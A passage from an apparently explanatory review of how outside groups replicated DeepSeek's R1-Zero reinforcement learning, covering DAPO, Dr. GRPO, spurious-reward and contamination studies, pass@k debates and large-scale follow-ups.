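Hu and colleagues call their model superior, but "equal" is fairer because leads of about a point or less are well within random variation. With the same recipe, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 17.9% on AIME 2024, one with 1.5 billion scored 3.5% and one with half a billion scored 1.0%, so the result depended heavily on the size of the base model.

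Hu and colleagues also advertise that training took a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek's, which is misleading because their steps were much larger. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from 8,192 answers in each of its 1,200 steps, 64 for each of 128 questions. DeepSeek later disclosed that its steps used 512 answers. If DeepSeek took ten times as many steps, it trained on about 6 million answers, compared with nearly 10 million for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Hu and colleagues don't report the total computing time, but they released the code, settings, training data and weights for all four sizes, far more than DeepSeek released for its trial.

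### DAPO's missing 17 points

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to follow DeepSeek more closely. Its first run with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's trial. *DAPO* (2025) concludes that the R1 report may have omitted details that are critical for training at this scale. The team then changed the algorithm step by step until it reached 50%:

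| Version, each including the changes above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping bound | 38 |
| Penalize excessive length gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 |

During training, the software cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length. A truncated answer usually has no final result, so the program marks it wrong. A sound solution that needed another 500 tokens therefore gets the same penalty as nonsense, which gives the model a confusing signal about its reasoning. The team first removed truncated answers from the updates, a change it calls overlong filtering, and this alone added 6 points.

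Later, the team added a penalty that grows with length:

$$R_{\mathrm{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |o| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |o|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |o| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |o| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

Here $|o|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. The program adds this number to the ordinary reward, which in DAPO is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than any wrong answer earns but less than a correct answer that ends before the penalty range.

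Early in the plain GRPO run, the model's answers to a question became almost identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse, and it is harmful because GRPO learns by comparing different answers. The team attributed it to the upper clipping bound, which limits how much the training can raise a token's probability in one round.

At the usual setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upper bound on the probability ratio is 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the bound is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The clip therefore limits how much more likely unusual choices can become, such as a rarely tried method, but lets familiar ones become nearly certain.

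DAPO keeps the lower bound at 0.8 but raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. This small difference compounds over successive rounds. If a token reached the upper bound in ten rounds in a row, its probability would rise from 0.01 to about 0.06 under the old limit and 0.12 under the new one. The team left the lower bound alone because lowering it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

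**Equal weight for every token.** DeepSeek's formula treats each answer as a unit, but the software has to work with tokens. In the original form of GRPO, as *DAPO* describes it, the software averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i m_i \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \frac{\sum_i L_i\,m_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the average of the clipped term over the tokens of answer $i$, and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in that answer. Take a group with one answer of 1,000 tokens and another of 9,000. Under the original rule each answer has half the weight, so a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as one in the long answer. Under DAPO's rule all 10,000 tokens count equally. The team wanted the model to learn more from good long solutions and to be punished properly for long stretches of repetition or gibberish. The gain was only one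 point, but the team reports that training became more stable.

GRPO gets no signal from a question when all 16 answers are correct, so more of each batch is wasted as the model improves. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, the chance that all 16 answers are correct is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups that are all right or all wrong and generates answers to more questions until the batch is full. This requires extra generation, but the model needed fewer updates, so the total training time barely changed. The score rose by 8 points.

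These numbers show only roughly which changes mattered most. The team averaged 32 attempts per problem, which leaves a chance error of nearly 2 points in the difference between two versions, so the one- and two-point gains could easily be noise. The table also gives only one score for each version, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would vary. Each gain also depends on the order in which the team added the changes, and dynamic sampling might have added more or less to plain GRPO. The team also removed the KL term from its final algorithm, but the table has no separate row for that change.

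It also had to prepare new data. It collected 17,000 problems from contest sites and the web and had a language model rewrite many of them so that the answer was a whole number. One original problem had the answer $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. In the new version, the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and the solver must find $k + m + n$, which is 19. The checker then only has to compare two integers, so it won't reject a correct answer for being written in an unexpected form.

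The team released this dataset and its training code, so another group can repeat the run, including any details missing from the written description. The team's score of 50% is not clearly better than DeepSeek's 47%, but the team closed the gap less than two months after R1's release.

### Two biases in the formula

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two problems in GRPO's algebra, both caused by division.

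Dividing by the length of an answer creates a length bias. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each token carries a penalty of 0.00058. If it is 10,000 tokens long, the penalty per token is a tenth of that. When an answer is correct, each token gets a larger boost if the answer is short. The training therefore favors short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong.

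This bias may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, which many readers took as a sign that it was learning to think more carefully. In an experiment with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that GRPO kept lengthening the answers even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. When they removed the division, the runaway growth stopped and wrong answers became much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in a separate analysis. In its experiments, a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer text than one trained only on right answers, as expected from this bias.

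The effect is less predictable in larger models. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, tested both ways of averaging on a model with 104 billion parameters. Equal weight per token made the answers grow, while averaging within each answer kept their length flat. This is nearly the opposite of the results reported in DAPO and by Liu and colleagues. Equal weight per token strengthens both the reward for correct long answers and the penalty for wrong ones, so its effect on length can't be predicted from the algebra alone and probably depends on how many of the long answers are correct.

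The other bias comes from dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is largest when half the answers are correct and shrinks toward zero for very easy and very hard questions, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer, GRPO | Without the division |
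|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under GRPO, a rare correct answer counts almost four times as much as one from an evenly split group. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would count about twice as much. An evenly split question still has more total influence, because the sizes of its 16 advantages add up to 16, compared with 7.7 for a hard question with one correct answer. Without the division its lead would be larger, at 8 to 1.9. Verma's *What Broke & Why* therefore overstates the effect when it says, in a chapter on these variants, that very easy and very hard questions outweigh evenly split ones.

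This bias may not be a defect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 questions, treating each as a single adjustable probability of success. GRPO improved relatively faster on questions with probabilities near 0 or 1, and it raised the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 99%. The simulation contains no language model, so it can't show what happens when learning one question helps with another. Still, a group that mainly wants progress on hard problems might reasonably keep the division.

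Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean, and the software divides each answer's sum over tokens by the same fixed number, such as the maximum length. They also found the length bias in all five popular open-source versions of PPO they examined, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Some differences between replications therefore come from code that doesn't match the published equations.

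Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, on the harder MATH problems. The training took 27 hours on eight A100 chips, or 216 GPU-hours, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. The final score equals 13 problems out of 30, which suggests a single attempt at each and an uncertainty of about 9 points. The team released the models and code, and reported that base models could already do much of what the training seemed to teach.

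| Project | Base model | Training problems | Algorithm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's trial | Qwen2.5-32B | Not released | GRPO | 47.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B | About 8,000 | GRPO | 27.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | PPO | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | Modified GRPO | 50 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, levels 3 to 5 | Dr. GRPO | 43.3 |

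### What DeepSeek's settings revealed

In September 2025, six months after these papers, DeepSeek published the settings of its 32B trial. Outsiders could finally compare their guesses with the original:

| Setting | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DeepSeek's 32B trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Answers per question | 16 | 64 | 16 |
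| Answers generated per round | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Answers per update | 512 | 8,192 | 512 |
| KL coefficient | None | None | 0.001 |
| Reference copy | None | None | Replaced every 400 steps |

DAPO had guessed DeepSeek's round and batch sizes exactly. Its learning rate was half of DeepSeek's, but that is unlikely to explain the 17 missing points. Tang and colleagues got similar results on their 104-billion-parameter model with every learning rate they tried from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$. They also found that the number of answers per question mainly affects speed. The model learned fastest per step with 32 answers and fastest in elapsed time with 8.

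The January report also gave no value for the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$, and this omission mattered more. Outsiders used the customary 0.2, but DeepSeek had used 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. DAPO raised the value from 0.2 to 0.28, a much smaller change in the same direction. Both teams had noticed that a tight clip discards useful information, but DAPO's team had to discover this without knowing DeepSeek's setting.

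Open-Reasoner-Zero used a clip value of 0.2 and still succeeded, probably because it updated the model only once per round, so the probability ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect. The problem appears only when a group uses the same round of answers for several updates, as DeepSeek and DAPO did.

Handling long answers probably took even more work, since DAPO's two changes for them together added 9 points. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens per answer and later twice that, while DAPO allowed 20,480. A longer limit cuts off fewer answers, so DeepSeek may never have needed such elaborate rules. Dynamic sampling and SimpleRL-Zoo's experiments showed that the choice of questions mattered too, and DeepSeek has still not released its questions.

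One test would be to rerun DAPO's plain GRPO baseline on DAPO's public dataset with DeepSeek's settings. If the score reached 47%, the missing settings would explain the gap. If it stayed near 30%, DeepSeek's data or some undisclosed detail would have to explain it. This test was impossible when the March papers were written because DeepSeek had not yet published the settings.

The KL term is the clearest case of a published ingredient that outsiders could do without. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B model did best without it, and both DAPO and Liu and colleagues left it out. DAPO argued that a model learning to write long traces has to move far from its starting point, so penalizing that movement makes little sense. Guo and colleagues noticed the same problem but solved it by regularly replacing the reference copy, so that the penalty never pulled the model all the way back to its starting point.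 The January report didn't mention these replacements, and anyone who took its formula literally and kept the original model as the reference would have held the training back.

But the KL term is useful in some cases. When Tang and colleagues removed it while training their 104-billion-parameter model with a more aggressive algorithm, the reward eventually crashed, whereas training with it remained stable. Results for the format reward are also mixed. Open-Reasoner-Zero succeeded without one, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments a loose format rule let the model add endless garbled text after its answer. They fixed this by rewarding only answers that closed both pairs of tags and then stopped.

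### Reinforcement learning on R1's students

Other projects began with DeepSeek's distilled models, so they aren't tests of R1-Zero. Those models had already learned to reason by training on 800,000 of DeepSeek's samples, and reinforcement learning only had to improve on that.

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning raised the average score across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from 57.8% to 72.8% for their 32B model and from 43.6% to 57.5% for their 7B model. The larger model beat R1 on both AIME exams and roughly equaled it on LiveCodeBench. The team, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, released the weights, training code and datasets.

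DeepScaleR did the same with DeepSeek's 1.5B model and, according to the title of its announcement, surpassed o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model. Other replications soon used its model. Zhang and colleagues report that Light-R1 used it to pick out hard problems before getting solutions from R1. R1 thus influenced some of these datasets through both the selection of problems and the traces.

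Gains of 14 or 15 points on an average of three tests are too large to be explained by sampling noise. But they come from He and colleagues' own evaluation, and the improvements reported for OpenRS, another project that began with a distilled model, mostly disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested it. If the Skywork result holds up, it shows that models distilled from R1 can surpass it in mathematics with a method that anyone can now download, but not whether outsiders could have made R1 itself.

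The starting point also has a large effect on the final score. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 without any reinforcement learning of its own, compared with 47% to 50% for the best reinforcement learning runs that began with the base model. Tang and colleagues saw a similar gap with their 104-billion-parameter model, which reached 71.2% through reinforcement learning and 86.2% by imitating a larger model's traces. For a group with a small model and a limited budget, imitating a strong reasoning model works better than repeating the reinforcement learning, although someone still has to train the strong model first.

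### At R1's scale

By July 2026, outsiders had repeated the R1-Zero step on a model larger than R1. Tang and colleagues, from Ant Group and three Chinese universities, started from Ant's base model. It has a trillion parameters and uses 63 billion of them for each token, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for R1. They applied reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, using 320 Nvidia H200 chips.

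They used some of the settings DeepSeek had disclosed: a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, 16 answers per question and a new reference copy every 400 steps. The reward also had two equal parts, for accuracy and format. After 3,600 steps, their model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Their model scored 84.2% on the 2026 exam, so memorized answers to old contest problems can't be the main explanation for its high scores.

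The team also made several changes:

- It gave up standard GRPO clipping for a method from the Chinese company MiniMax. Ordinary clipping can remove a token from the update altogether. MiniMax's version caps how much the token counts but always keeps it in.
- It raised the length limit in stages, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, doubling it every 800 steps.
- It moved from easy problems to hard ones, and let a language model judge the answers when simple rules became unreliable.

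Training systems usually use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the weights. Because of rounding, the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token from the same weights, a mismatch that does not appear in the GRPO formula. These differences build up over thousands of steps. In a test on the 104-billion-parameter model, a standard setup collapsed within about 800 steps. The team fixed this by changing the probability ratio in the update to account for the mismatch. Its numerator now comes from the training program and its denominator from the program that generated the answer. The team also used more precise arithmetic in the two places where rounding errors grow fastest.

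The same paper independently tested DAPO. On the smaller model, both DAPO and MiniMax's method learned faster than plain GRPO but were less stable. DAPO's changes are therefore useful to other teams, but training still needs careful tuning.

Ring-Zero is good evidence for DeepSeek's central claim that a large base model can learn strong reasoning from rewards for correct answers. It is weaker evidence about R1-Zero's score, because Ant's base model is bigger and newer than V3-Base, its training text may contain more worked reasoning, and the algorithm is different. Starting from V3-Base would remove the differences in base model and training text.

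None of the projects described here repeated R1's full four-stage pipeline, and Open-R1, which planned to, had not done so by May 2026. Tang and colleagues did use one of DeepSeek's ideas. After the first round of reinforcement learning, they went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on shortened correct answers from the trained model, which raised the AIME 2024 score to 92.3%. A second round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 93.5%, and a third taught the model to adjust the length of its reasoning but slightly reduced its accuracy.

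But the pipeline used no cold-start examples from human annotators and no reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its main results include only mathematics tests. These experiments therefore do not test the part of the recipe that made R1 readable, better at programming and useful in conversation.

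## How much of the result comes from the base model

There is good evidence that outside groups followed DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method for R1-Zero and that their models improved, although each group changed some settings. Showing that the method caused the improvement requires a comparison with other kinds of training. A score may rise because the training rewards correct answers, or because almost any further training would bring out something the base model had already learned.

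Most of these projects also started from the same family of base models, Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Zeng and colleagues are an exception because they also improved models from three other families. Qwen2.5 was an unusually good starting point. When Liu and colleagues gave several base models eight attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, the Qwen2.5 models did best, ahead of even the far larger V3-Base.

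### Training with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
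| it matches the original model's most common answer, using only problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box meant for the final result | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but the effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards had little effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and the OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

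The effect of the rewards also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other kinds of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, so a random reward is as likely to lower an answer's probability as to raise it. Without clipping, these changes should cancel out. But once a token's probability has moved outside the clipping bounds, the algorithm ignores updates that would move it further out and still accepts those that would bring it back.

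Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why clipping favors tokens that are already likely. Such tokens can never reach the upper bound, so clipping can raise their probability after a fall but never lower it after a rise. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can reach both bounds, so clipping doesn't favor it. Over many rounds, the model does more of what it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the score rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

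Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful tendency to write Python code in its answers, along with the output it expected, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got much of the benefit without any training by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

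The starting score was also misleadingly low. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's usual prompt template, 69.0% with the bare question and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Training with random rewards raised the score to about 71%, barely above the bare-question score. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, which is 9 or 10 points above the bare-question score, compared with 29 points above the starting score. The two teams' test settings differed somewhat. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several papers on reinforcement learning for weak baselines like this one, and argue that training should at least beat better prompting, which requires no further training.

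This doesn't prove that the replications' gains were spurious. The replications rewarded correct answers, and the clipping effect can't explain all of their gains. Clipping didn't affect Open-Reasoner-Zero's training, and DeepSeek set the clipping limit so loosely in R1's first round of reinforcement learning that clipping would rarely have occurred. But a higher score on a Qwen model doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding correct answers. The ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a random-reward control and testing several model families.

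### Had Qwen2.5 seen the test problems?

Memorization is another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of each test problem and checked whether they could write the rest. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". Qwen2.5-7B wrote the exact missing words, "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different problem.

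The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sharp drop on the two newer tests is strong evidence that the older problems were in Qwen2.5's training data. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's developers acknowledge in their technical report on Qwen2.5-Math that contamination is possible because MATH's training and test problems are so similar.

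AIME 2024 matters most for the R1 replications, and a rate of 20% on that test is six problems. Wu and colleagues didn't test the 32-billion-parameter model that DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero used, and it may have memorized more. But six memorized problems would add at most 20 points, and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1%, about 44 points above the 4.5% that Zeng and colleagues measured for the untrained model. Memorization could account for a substantial part of the gain, but probably not most of it.

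Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on problems it couldn't have seen. They used a program to generate random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, and set aside 700 of each length for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 by helping the model retrieve memorized answers.

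That conclusion goes further than the experiment. Long arithmetic is a different task from contest mathematics, and the reward was different too, because it gave partial credit for answers close to the right number. Other results also point away from memorization:

- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports similar odd effects on logic tasks with no sign of contamination, and argues that they depend on how good the model already is at the task.
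- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an early version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The strings contained no problems, only a general instruction to solve one, but accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen.

The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers three explanations for the improvement: clipping, contamination and the model's existing strength. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. But under all three explanations, the improvement comes from something the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

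### Self-checking in DeepSeek's own base model

R1-Zero's best-known behavior was stopping to recheck its work. Liu and colleagues ran its base model, V3-Base, on 500 MATH problems and found a fair amount of self-checking before any reinforcement learning. In one answer the model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also checked their work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with rechecking weren't necessarily more accurate. The training therefore amplified an existing habit, and how often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of how well it reasons.

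DeepSeek's own account supports this. Guo and colleagues say that V3-Base's training text contained a large number of reasoning traces, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. So although R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, its base model had already been trained on many worked examples, perhaps including some of the OpenAI-generated answers on the web pages in its training data.

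V3-Base was still closer to a plain text predictor than Qwen2.5. Given a bare question, the Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer it, while V3-Base was the least likely of the models tested to do so. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on questions joined to their answers, which would have had some of the effect of supervised fine-tuning. If so, the groups that started from Qwen2.5 had an easier job than DeepSeek, and their success is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can do with an ordinary base model.

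### New abilities or more reliable ones

If base models can already reason to some extent, reinforcement learning may only make them do it more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

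$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 5% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model looks nine times as good as the base model on a single attempt. But given enough attempts, the base model solves both problems, so it could already solve a wider range of problems than the trained model.

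Yue and colleagues found this crossover in real models, including those from SimpleRL-Zoo and DAPO. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

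A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by chance. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the grade-school math test, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where passing all the test cases by guessing is nearly impossible.

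Reliability is still valuable, because a user with 128 candidate answers needs some way to tell which one is right, while a user with a trained model may need only one answer. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 was therefore a real improvement for users. But if Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable, and the base model's training data limited what it could achieve.

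Distillation seems to work differently from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model beat its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested. It had learned from a stronger model, while a model in reinforcement learning learns only from its own attempts.

Later work disputes the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve others as training went on, so the total solved can fall even while the model learns something new. Some of the apparent gains could be luck. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so it could succeed on a second set of attempts without having learned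 anything. More convincingly, when the researchers limited the updates to problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A long solution fails if any step fails, so small gains in reliability at each step multiply. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will succeed about once in 27,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 12% of attempts. The second model may have no new skill, but it can solve a problem that the first almost never solves.

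Researchers have also looked for changes inside the models, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and present by the end, although many others already existed in the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be right, since the two papers measure different things.

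Tang and colleagues report both effects in their trillion-parameter model, with an early phase of "discovery" followed by a longer phase of "sharpening". They describe the discovery phase as unlocking dormant pathways, so even what the model discovered may have come partly from what the base model had learned.

Both sides accept that reinforcement learning needs at least some correct answers to reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) confirms this and shows that adding easier problems got the training started. The resulting skills could carry over to harder tasks that the base model had never solved, but the model still has to solve the easier problems sometimes. Theoretical work summarized in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly concludes that in many cases reinforcement learning needs a base model with a reasonable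 chance of producing the right answers.

### Reinforcement learning on a fully open base model

With a fully open base model, researchers can search the training text for test problems instead of inferring from the model's behavior that it was trained on them. They can also change one part of the data, train again and see how that affects reinforcement learning. Ai2 did both with Olmo 3.

Ai2 assembled about 13,300 mathematics problems for its RL-Zero models, mostly from the public datasets behind DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and similar projects. It grouped similar problems in the larger collections and kept one from each group, then dropped any problem that the base model solved in all eight attempts. It also removed problems that overlapped with the base model's training data or with the tests.

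During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. Its starting and final scores were close to those of DAPO, which used a model more than four times as large and about ten times as many steps. Pass@32 also rose, which Ai2 takes as evidence that the training pushed the model beyond its initial abilities. This is limited evidence against Yue and colleagues, because their base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

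Ai2 also ran the random-reward control. The scores stayed flat or fell on every test, so in this case the gains depended on rewarding correct answers. Ai2 reads the result as confirmation that it had removed the test problems from the training data. The control alone can't prove this, since OLMo 2 failed to improve with random rewards in one study and improved greatly in another. But anyone can check Ai2's claim directly by searching the training data.

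Ai2 tested the base model's contribution directly by comparing two early versions of Olmo 3 that differed in their midtraining, a late phase of base-model training on selected data. One version had been trained on too little reasoning text, and during reinforcement learning its answers stayed short and it didn't learn to backtrack or check its work. The other developed longer, more complex reasoning. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a small Llama model scored higher after reinforcement learning if they first trained it on more mathematical text.

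These experiments support DeepSeek's claim that rewarding correct answers can greatly improve a base model's reasoning, but they also show that the result depends on the data the model was trained on beforehand. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that model size matters too, since their trillion-parameter model did far better than their 104-billion-parameter one with much the same method. A group that applies R1's recipe to a different base model therefore has no reason to expect the same score as R1.

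For R1 itself, the split between recipe and base model remains unknown. Even if an outside group repeated R1-Zero's training from V3-Base and matched DeepSeek's score exactly, it wouldn't know how much of the result came from V3-Base's private training text. Finding that out would require the base model's data to be open, as well as the post-training recipe.

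## Whether published recipes speed up progress

Outside groups learned a lot from DeepSeek's recipe, but it doesn't follow that publishing it made AI progress faster. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The recipe let outsiders train reasoning models sooner.
2. They would not soon have found the method by themselves.
3. Know-how was holding them back, more than a shortage of computing power or data.
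4. The gain reached the leading laboratories as well as their followers.

If only the fourth is false, publishing a recipe helps weaker developers catch up, but the most capable models arrive no earlier.

### How quickly others followed

By the end of 2024, anyone could download the Qwen2.5 base models, large collections of mathematics problems and the paper that introduced GRPO. OpenAI had shown that reasoning training worked. Even so, published work on reinforcement learning for language models had produced no competitive results, according to the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, results from other groups appeared quickly:

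| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 24, 2025 | TinyZero teaches a small model an arithmetic puzzle by reinforcement learning |
| January 28 | Hugging Face announces Open-R1 |
| March 5 | Alibaba's Qwen team releases QwQ-32B and calls it comparable to R1 |
| March | Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO match DeepSeek's 32B trial; Liu and colleagues correct the GRPO formula |
| May 26 | Open-R1 completes its distilled 7B model |
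| June | *OpenThoughts* publishes its experiments on reasoning data |
| September 17 | *Nature* publishes DeepSeek's paper, with many of the missing settings |
| November | Ai2 releases Olmo 3 with its data, code and checkpoints |
| July 2026 | Ring-Zero repeats the R1-Zero step on a model with a trillion parameters |

Some of these results, such as Open-R1's distilled model, depended more on R1's downloadable weights than on DeepSeek's recipe. TinyZero, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO are better evidence of the recipe's effect because they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. They suggest that the recipe saved less time as the models got bigger. Outsiders needed four days for a puzzle-solving model and about two months to match DeepSeek's 32B trial, but a year and a half to repeat the R1-Zero step at R1's scale.

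Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models "one way or another". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said it had "kick-started a revolution" as other groups tried to extend its methods beyond mathematics and code. Tunstall had a stake in the matter because Hugging Face was running Open-R1. But the March papers support his view, since they were all attempts to match or explain DeepSeek's results.

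In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They contrast it with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open models from 2026 that can handle many of the programming tasks companies pay for. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, since people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025. But if it is roughly right, R1 mattered more as a demonstration for researchers than as a product.

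### Other teams were already close

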